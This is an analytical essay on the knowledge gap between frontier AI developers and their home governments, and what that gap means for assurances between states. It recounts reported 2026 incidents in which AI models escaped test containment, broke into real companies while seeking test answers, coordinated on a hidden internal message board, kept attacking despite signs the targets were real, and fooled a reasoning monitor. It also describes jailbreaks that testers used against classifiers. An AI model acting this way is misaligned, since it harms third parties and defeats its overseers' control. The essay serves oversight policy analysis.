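# What governments know about their own frontier AI developers, and how it limits what they can tell other states

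## Why does it matter to other states what a government knows about its own AI developers?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Nearly all of these companies are American or Chinese, and shareholders, not states, own them. A company's home government is the government of the state where it is based and whose law binds it first. When that government tells other states about frontier AI on its territory, it can pass on only what the companies have told it or what its own officials have found out.

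The knowledge gap is the difference between what a developer knows about its models and conduct and what its home government knows. The gap matters to other states because they have to rely on the government's word whenever it makes a declaration, which is a formal statement to them about activities on its territory. For instance, a government might declare that no company there is training a model above an agreed size.

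### Information and cooperation between rivals

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane asked why self-interested states cooperate when no higher authority enforces their bargains. He began with an example from the economist Ronald Coase, in which soot from a paint factory falls on a laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay it some sum between the two figures to stop, leaving both better off. But the bargain needs a legal framework, perfect information and costless negotiation, and Keohane pointed out that world politics offers none of these. International regimes (agreed rules and procedures, often with an organisation attached) partly make up for their absence. He ranked supplying information as the most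 important thing regimes do.

Keohane used George Akerlof's account of the used-car market to explain what goes wrong when states lack reliable information about one another. The seller knows whether the car is a "lemon" and the buyer does not. The buyer is aware of this and holds back, so some sales that would have suited both of them never happen. Regimes ease the problem between states by setting standards for judging a government's conduct, and sometimes by having a secretariat give every member the same unbiased information. Keohane also thought that closed decision-making puts governments at a disadvantage, because partners who cannot judge their commitment will discount whatever they offer. More talk does not help much. He cited Thomas Schelling, who had asked in 1960 how the United States could convince the Soviet Union that it was not planning a surprise attack. Schelling answered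 that telling the truth would not be enough without some way of "authenticating certain facts".

Keohane's cases came mostly from trade, money and energy, and realists such as John Mearsheimer doubted that institutions matter much where security is at stake. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) replied that information should, if anything, matter more there. Realists themselves hold that states plan for the worst because they cannot be sure what rivals intend. Such planning is expensive, and a state that learns more about its rivals can do less of it. Keohane and Martin acknowledged that institutions help only where states have substantial interests in common. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies the argument to AI, listing unequal information among the barriers that states might build institutions to overcome.

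### Why states would want to know about each other's AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a state that is careful with its own AI systems weakens its own industry by doing so, and may still suffer the hazards of other states' systems. This is one reason states have a common interest in knowing what the others are doing.

Other states also have reason to want to know how strong a government's AI developers are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI is hard to count the way planes or missiles can be, and that current methods of measuring its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and in a crisis each may expect to win.

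States have made expensive mistakes about their rivals' strength even when it could be counted. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the US Air Force in 1957 expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When Washington discovered its error in 1961, the Soviet Union had 4 and the United States had 40. By 1965 the American total had passed 1,000.

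But the same paper gives a reason for caution, because in its formal model more information does not always make a race safer. Two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each has a research capability $x$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, which lowers its performance to $x - s$. The state with the higher performance is more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on a parameter $m$, the "decisiveness" of the race. At $m = 0$ luck alone decides the winner, and as $m$ grows the smallest lead becomes enough to win. The winner then uses the technology, which causes a disaster for both states with probability $1 - s$.

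When states can see each other's capability, they compete less if they are far apart, but both cut safety to get ahead if they are close. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. With the plotted values, open knowledge is safer than each state knowing only its own capability as long as $m$, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6.

In their model, a race in which neither state knows even its own capability is always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to gamble. I doubt this result applies to frontier AI well enough to justify leaving governments ignorant.

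In the model, the actor that lacks the information also decides how much to invest in safety. In frontier AI, the developer makes most of those decisions and knows far better than its government how its AI systems perform, so the government's uncertainty does not by itself make its companies more careful.

### Two steps from the developer to other states

According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, a state that wanted to halt, slow or merely steer AI development would need to be able to monitor training within its own borders. Its rivals would also need to be able to confirm what it reports, since a state that holds back alone risks falling behind. Even a government that honestly tracks every AI chip on its territory has to prove this to others.

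Information about AI developers passes first to their home government, and then from that government to other states. Proposals for international oversight tend to follow the same order. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with national rules that assure each government about its own companies, then having an international agency harmonise and monitor those rules. In many of the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the monitored party claims that its AI activities are acceptable, then grants enough access for someone else to confirm the claim. If the monitored party is a state, it needs information about its developers to make that claim.

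Other states can also learn about AI developers without the home government's help, by spying, reading what companies publish and testing released models. These methods work worst for what a company keeps internal, so foreign governments most need the home government's help there.

Keohane was concerned above all with governments' intentions, and a government can be presumed to know its own. But companies hold the facts at issue in frontier AI. In the used-car comparison, a home government may therefore be like a dealer who resells a car without inspecting it. Even if the dealer is honest, the car may be defective. Keohane came closest to this problem when he discussed "irresponsibility", by which he meant making commitments that one may be unable to keep. A sensible partner will discount those commitments too, however sincere they are.

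### Why the first nuclear states had less of this problem

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. After the war, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new Atomic Energy Commission the sole owner of the material for bombs and of every plant able to produce enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private contractors could run the plants, but their contracts had to require them to report to the Commission, accept frequent inspections by its employees, and get its permission before subcontracting any work. This control meant the government had little trouble finding out its own production figures, which it kept secret.

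In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Jake Sullivan (2024), then the US national security adviser, contrasted AI's development with that of nuclear physics and space exploration, in which the American government had played an early and critical part. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, issued the same day, described the recent shift in the field as occurring "mostly outside of Government". The government is also a less important customer for AI companies than for makers of fighter jets, whose main customer it is. Chilukuri (2024), of the Center for a New American Security, observed that AI companies sell mostly to other private companies and to foreign governments, so Washington cannot count on learning about their products as a buyer.

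A government can know what happens inside a privately owned facility. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point to American nuclear facilities, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. Governments have no comparable right to inspect frontier AI developers.

### The companies and the authorities

In the United States, the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The government tests their models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives it a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and reports that its staff have been answering informally to a White House office.

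CAISI's work depends on pre-deployment access, which is permission for a government body to test a model before the developer releases it. Executive Order 14409 asks companies for this access to powerful new models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework that followed in August 2026 is voluntary and concerns models' hacking abilities. A "covered frontier model" is one that the government selects for early access based on a classified test of those abilities.

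Britain's best-known developer, Google DeepMind, is based in London and owned by an American company. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models for the British government, and most of those models come from American companies.

China's leading developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, registers generative AI services before companies offer them to the public. In 2024 Belfield named a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, as one candidate for the country's counterpart to AISI.

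Most states have no frontier developer, so they rely on what foreign developers and governments tell them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that their cyber defenders' knowledge of AI-enabled attacks should not depend on voluntary disclosure by a single firm.

### Ignorance, delay and withholding

Suppose one state asks another whether any of its developers has lost control of a model, and gets no useful answer. The home government may never have learned of such an event, may learn of it too late to give a useful answer, or may know and prefer not to say.

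Governments are likely to know least about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without any release to outsiders. Outsiders learn about a released model because customers complain about it and researchers and journalists examine it, but they have no such view of a model's use inside the company. A model used internally may also run with fewer safeguards than the public version and have wider powers, such as changing the company's code or launching new training runs. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably determine for themselves which internal systems exist, what these can do or how companies use them. They also see a circular problem, because regulators need information to oversee these systems but could compel companies to provide it only through oversight.

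Belfield writes that until shortly before 2024, governments learned of a new leading model when its developer announced it, unless the company chose to tell them sooner. The rules on incident reports still allow delay. In these reports, a developer tells an authority that a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm, or has escaped its limits. California's law gives developers 15 days to report, and New York's will give them 72 hours once it is in force. Any time the home government then takes to warn other states adds to the delay.

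A government can also withhold information it already has. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not published the testing framework it had completed the month before. The White House could have released it without learning anything new from any company.

Ignorance, delay and unwillingness to share can look identical from abroad, because in each case the other state receives no reply or a vague one. They need different remedies: better access and reporting at home would reduce ignorance and delay, but would not change a government's preference for keeping quiet. The three can also overlap, since a government may avoid asking a question so that it does not have to answer it later, and a testing body may know things that never reach the diplomats. Some facts are unknown even to the developers, who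 often discover what a model can do only after training it.

Secrecy is the familiar explanation for what states do not tell each other, and it was mostly the right one for early nuclear weapons. With frontier AI, it is less clear how much governments know that they could keep secret. If a government told its rivals everything it knew about its own developers, they might learn a great deal or very little. If they would learn very little, then ignorance limits what that government can tell other states more than secrecy does.

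## What do developers know that their governments do not?

A government can estimate a developer's chip purchases without asking the developer, but it has almost no way to find out for itself what an unreleased model can do. Most other things developers know are harder for a government to find out than chip purchases but easier than the capabilities of unreleased models.

### Models before release

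The engineers who run a training job know about it, and so do the executives who allocated the chips. An outsider might notice that a data centre is drawing a lot of power, but that power could be for serving customers. Companies have a reason to keep training runs secret. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts early knowledge of a new run as sensitive business information that competitors could use.

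A government that learned of a training run would still have to work out how capable the resulting model was. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide, because a model can also use more or less computing while it works on a problem. Charnock and colleagues note that using more can raise its effective abilities far beyond what its training would suggest.

A developer's evaluation teams measure what its models can do, often long before anyone else can. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but was still months from release. The public knew about it because OpenAI had announced the result. When a company doesn't announce its results,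 a government needs access to the model or the test results to learn what the model can do, and the company holds both.

### Use of AI inside the company

The employees who use an internal model know that it exists, and the people who run the company's systems know what it is allowed to change. But the company may not have deployed it on any particular day. Kwon and Casper describe how a model can pass gradually from experiments to work that the company relies on, while staff retrain it and split it into variants for different jobs. Even a cooperative company might have trouble telling a government when it deployed a model or how many models it has.

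Much of this internal use is in AI research itself, and companies have published scattered figures on it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* put the share of Google's new code written by AI at over 25 per cent in 2025. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting his company's share at about 90 per cent. By 2026 Anthropic was reporting that one of its models had made staff four times as productive on average.

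None of these figures measures how much of the research AI is doing. A model can write most of the code while people still choose every experiment. The company's own records would reveal more, such as how long its models work without human direction and how many of their changes a person reviews. A government might infer something from an unusually quick series of releases, but only after the research was finished. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026, and outsiders depend on OpenAI to tell them whether it has succeeded.

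Computing resources are much harder to hide. In 2025 the cost of the largest training runs was approaching $1 billion, and chip makers, builders and electricity suppliers each see part of that spending. A government could add up a company's total capacity from their records, but it could not see how the company divides that capacity between training, serving customers and running its own internal models. A shift towards internal use can be a sign that the company is automating its research. Companies treat the division as sensitive for the same reason, and Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing it could push competitors to automate faster.

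Training methods leave fewer traces. Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, so a competitor may well know more about a company's methods than that company's government does. These methods can directly affect safety. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other AI agents. The report concludes that persistence can make misaligned behaviour worse. An official who had known about this training beforehand would have had good reason to ask how OpenAI was containing the model.

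### Breaches and misbehaviour

People outside a company may learn of a breach before its security team does. The thief knows first, and if the thief works for a foreign intelligence service, a foreign state may know about the breach while the home government does not. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* mentions no known tie between that hacker and a foreign government. Outside security researchers can also find weaknesses, as they did with DeepSeek's databases in January 2025. Breaches are one of the few things a home government could learn about on its own, since its intelligence services watch foreign hackers.

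When a model misbehaves during a test, the evidence is in records on the company's servers, even if nobody has read them. Testers may run the same exercise thousands of times, and no person reads every transcript. In 2026, some serious cases went unnoticed for months.

### A regulator's circular problem

Kwon and Casper see a circular problem in overseeing internal deployment. A regulator normally has to establish that an activity falls under its authority before it can demand information, judge whether the company has complied and punish it if not. With internal AI systems, that authority depends on facts such as how much computing went into a model, what the model can do and how the company uses it. But the company does not have to reveal those facts until the regulator has established its authority.

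Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and the model itself from any developer the bill covers. But the department would first have to know which developers are covered, and the bill's ban on non-compliant systems applies only when a system leaves the company. They conclude that a company could run a very capable internal system for years in breach of the law. Nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

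A regulator may not know which companies to ask or what systems those companies have. Chip purchases and power use provide much of the evidence needed to identify the companies. Suppliers would notice a company spending a billion dollars on a training run, and the leading American developers are already well known. A law could cover every company that spends more than a set amount on computing, and a regulator could establish that spending without the company's help. New York achieves a similar result by requiring large developers to register.

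As Kwon and Casper point out, a register of developers does not show what systems they run, and neither do records of their electricity use. Staff know more, but to report a problem an employee has to recognise it, understand that it matters to a regulator and risk their career. Job advertisements and departures may hint at what a company is working on, but they give little indication of what a particular model can do. Leaks can be very informative, but regulators cannot plan around accidents like the one in July 2025, when a staffer at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

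Victims are another source of information. Six months after Kwon and Casper wrote that internal deployment gives outsiders no signals, OpenAI's internal model left evidence in the logs of the company it had attacked. But this signal is also unreliable, because other companies did not notice when AI models entered their systems that year.

A regulator that already knows about a developer could ask it to list every internal model above a certain size, without having heard of any of them. This also weakens their objection that a power to demand information is of little use to a regulator that does not know what to request. The regulator would then have to judge whether the list was complete, which would be difficult. For the leading companies, then, the problem is mostly checking their answers, and establishing authority over them should be easier.

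### Two models before the public saw them

Outsiders can date little of a model's history before its announcement, as the case of Claude Mythos shows. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and wrote that it was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", a phrase that Charnock and colleagues quote. This establishes that wide internal use began before the announcement, but not when. Anthropic also attributed the fourfold gain in staff productivity to this model.

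In April, Anthropic released the model only to a small group of trusted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because it considered the model too good at hacking for a wider release. The Irish Examiner's *Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown weakness in firm's digital defence* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the participants. Defence Industry Europe, a small trade site, reports in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* that government cybersecurity specialists had limited access from the same month. If that is right, some officials got to use the model at about the same time as several large companies, and after Anthropic's own staff.

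Anthropic released a later version more widely. The company launched Claude Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some cybersecurity safeguards lifted for a small group of users, according to the launch announcement as relayed in VPNCentral's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test*. Both were in use by June 2026, when the government raised a national security concern and Anthropic temporarily suspended access to them.

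The history of OpenAI's internal model is more exact because the company had to reconstruct it after the break-in. Only a small number of employees used the model, and OpenAI never meant to release it. The OpenAI report shows that the model was in use by 26 June 2026, when an agent running on it created an unauthorised account on an internal server. The public first heard of the model on 21 July, and OpenAI stopped all work with it on 25 July. The model was therefore running for at least three and a half weeks before the public knew of it, and without the break-in outsiders might never have heard of it.

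### Break-ins during security tests

Developers test how well their models can hack by giving them a made-up target and asking them to retrieve hidden information from it. They switch off some safeguards during these tests to measure the model's full ability. The target is supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but in several tests in 2026 it wasn't sealed off or the model found a way out, and models entered the systems of real companies.

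The OpenAI case came to light first. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to a test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data, unaware that its models were responsible. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover the connection on 20 July, and the company made it public the next day.

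This announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. One model got into a company's database and reached several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

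On 5 August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during a test. Meta said that Irregular, an independent testing company, had mistakenly left the model with internet access (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta was still investigating then.

Google's case took longer to become public. Its Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, during another test run by Irregular. The Wall Street Journal revealed this in September, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), and Google then confirmed it. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

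| Developer | Break-in | Developer noticed | Government knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | White House adviser briefed, date unclear | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | Unclear | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | Unclear | September |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August |
| Google | May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | September |

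The dates on which governments learned of these events are the hardest to establish. A White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed on the OpenAI incident, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*, but it is unclear whether the briefing came before the public announcement. Anthropic's July post describes notifying Irregular, the victims and the package registry. It doesn't mention notifying a government, though Anthropic may have done so.

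California collects incident reports, but CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain their contents through records requests. Outsiders would therefore have trouble finding out whether a company told the state about an incident, or when.

Congress seems to have relied on public information. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI asking for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). The letter's footnotes cite only OpenAI's public post and press articles. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations covering tests of frontier models in a letter about Meta's incident.

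Anthropic's AI models broke into real companies in January and April 2026, and Google's did in May. If another state had asked Washington that June whether any American model had done this, the correct answer would have been yes. Washington could not have learned this from Anthropic, which did not discover its own models' break-ins until July and August. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would not have helped, because Anthropic could not report break-ins it had not noticed.

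A government might have done better to ask Irregular, which was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests. Irregular had not noticed the faulty setup in Anthropic's tests before late July either, but once it knew, a government could have asked it about several developers at once.

The British government knew of one case because it had run the test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's testing. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

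### What the developers themselves did not know

It is not always clear when a company knows something. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers had found that the models swapped messages on an improvised internal message board before the Hugging Face break-in, without the company's knowledge. According to OpenAI's later report, one internal team had seen some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to a hacking test and saw the message board, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand the message board's significance. If OpenAI had sent the government a sincere report that month, the people approving it might have left out what their colleagues had seen.

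The first accounts of the incident were also wrong or incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the more capable of the two models involved "pre-release". A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It added that its models had also used four accounts on other services during the incident. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut that down too.

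Anthropic had similar trouble with its review, whose first search missed a set of test records containing the January incident. Staff found the records in August while gathering files for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used an automated scan to select 9.2 million for its Claude model to review, and found no further incidents as serious. In October, it also reported that its agents had meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

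Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which models behave in ways their developers don't intend. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and their written reasoning often repeated this. By September Anthropic regretted having relied on that reasoning. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, and the model mostly kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue.

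Tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted targets. One of its newer monitoring systems, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The company looked through its training for a root cause but could not identify a single one.

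The developer also could not be sure how much its later models had improved. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do to a real target.

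Even if a government received everything its developers knew, it would also receive their mistakes. A company's report could establish that the company had found no sign of a dangerous behaviour in its tests, but not that the behaviour was absent. A government that firmly assured other states of its absence would be claiming more than anyone at the company knew.

Outside testers can sometimes find what a developer has missed. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI access to unreleased versions of their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how the government testers found several ways round them, including "universal jailbreaks", which get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. For a time, the testers knew something about the companies' products that the companies did not, but only because the companies had given them access.

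## What do access agreements let the US government see?

The US government tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements can let officials examine a model early and closely, but officials learn much less about the company that built it.

### Agreements with five companies

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, with the body now called CAISI. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that CAISI would get access to major new models before and after public release. The two sides would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and CAISI would suggest safety improvements. Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what the parties intend without legally binding them.

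Over the following year, Anthropic moved from initial consultations to giving government testers access at several stages of a model's development, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements left out the other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

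On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its first two agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI did not explain there what the renegotiation had changed, but the stated purpose had shifted from mostly safety in the 2024 announcement to national security in the 2026 one. One stated aim in 2026 was for officials to understand "the state of international AI competition".

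Meta is missing from these announcements and from the list of companies with pre-deployment agreements in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), published in July. Two weeks later, Meta confirmed its own model's break-in.

### One evaluation, step by step

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in some detail an evaluation of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. CAISI received early access, which helped its team understand how the system was built, but the team attacked the system after OpenAI had released it. Testers working under a "pre-deployment" agreement may therefore find a flaw only when the public is already using the product.

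Companies provide different access for different tests. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards, because testers can't tell whether a model is capable of carrying out a dangerous request if it refuses. Anthropic provided a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Anthropic also gave them internal documents on its safeguards and their known weaknesses. Testers could see how close each attempt came to getting through because they had access to the scores from Anthropic's classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers.

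The agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can draw on secret knowledge of weapons or hacking. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they regularly give feedback through a group of government experts called the TRAINS Taskforce. OpenAI says CAISI's tests cover cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, as well as other national security matters. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent more narrowly, looking for ways an outsider could take over the product.

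CAISI found two security flaws. Its team at first thought OpenAI's other protections would prevent attackers from using them. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

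Anthropic received similar help. Government testers found, for example, that they could get content past the classifiers by adding a false note that a human had reviewed it. One of their attacks led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

The public learned about this work mostly from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account on 12 September 2025. About two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) directed readers to those accounts and added no results of its own. CAISI has been more open about a Chinese developer. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentions. A foreign government that wanted to know what CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

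### How much CAISI can test

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of leading models that had not yet been released. NIST did not break the figure down by company or say how many of the tests took place before release. It is also unclear how many of the unreleased models the companies planned to launch rather than keep for themselves.

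CAISI does this work with roughly 30 staff. Rasser, who wants Congress to make it an independent agency with more money, puts its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. Even if CAISI had spent all of this on the 40 evaluations, each would have cost less than $750,000. Rasser says CAISI spends about a tenth as much as its British counterpart, and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year.

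The companies can put far more into testing a single model than CAISI can. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before launching its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026. CAISI therefore depends partly on the companies' help. At the end of June, Anthropic promised to provide computing resources for government testing and to assign technical staff to work with the evaluators. Such help improves the tests, but it also means that the company being tested supplies some of the staff and computing resources used to test it.

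CAISI's leadership has been unsettled too. Chris Fall became director in 2026 after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out four days into the job. The commerce secretary can dismiss the director at any time.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gave the intelligence and security agencies a larger part in this work. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had only a consulting role.

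The agencies first had to create a classified benchmark to measure how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to decide what level of ability makes a model a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides this after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know exactly what the threshold is.

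They then had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The company can also work with officials to choose those partners. They might include hospitals, banks or power companies that need to fix their software before hackers get similar tools.

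The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that gave the government two days would still comply with the order. But the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does, so officials could have more than 30 days before a general release.

The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. What the government can learn through the order therefore depends on what companies agree to show it.

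Officials may learn more than the test results. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face more probing questions about how they built a model, what data they trained it on and what their own tests found. Officials also learn about models by using them. In a memorandum three days after the order, Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to agency staff.

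### What the order leaves out

The access period leads up to a planned release, so it does not fit a model that a company intends to keep for itself. The company could still ask for a determination while the model is under development, but it would have little reason to.

On June 26, after discussions with senior officials, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. By then, it was already running the internal research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in. The government had focused on GPT-5.6, which was about to reach the public. CAISI's agreements can extend to unreleased models, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI had shown CAISI the internal model.

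The order also covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be designated a covered frontier model. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry as well as in cybersecurity, but only its cybersecurity capability would count towards designation. The order does not provide for measuring how well a model can automate AI research or how often it disobeys its users. OpenAI did report that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users had asked for, though it still did so rarely. CAISI can test for other dangers under its own agreements, but these are voluntary too.

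Finally, a developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned that refusals, narrow criteria, or reviews too short to find the risks could leave gaps in coverage. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so the government would need to see it before release to have any chance of acting on what it found. But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left these developers out when it previewed its framework to industry.

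### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. For weeks beforehand, the US government had been trying to get round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours trying, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

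Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, then found a narrower way round the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about this. On 12 June, within about a day, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to provide either model to any foreign person without a licence. The ban applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users.

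The letter did not specify the danger, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. The company then tested other models on the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could find all of them and that every model tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but a group of security experts who had written to the government reached a similar one. Their organiser, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, argued that Amazon had bypassed a protection that other models lacked (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*).

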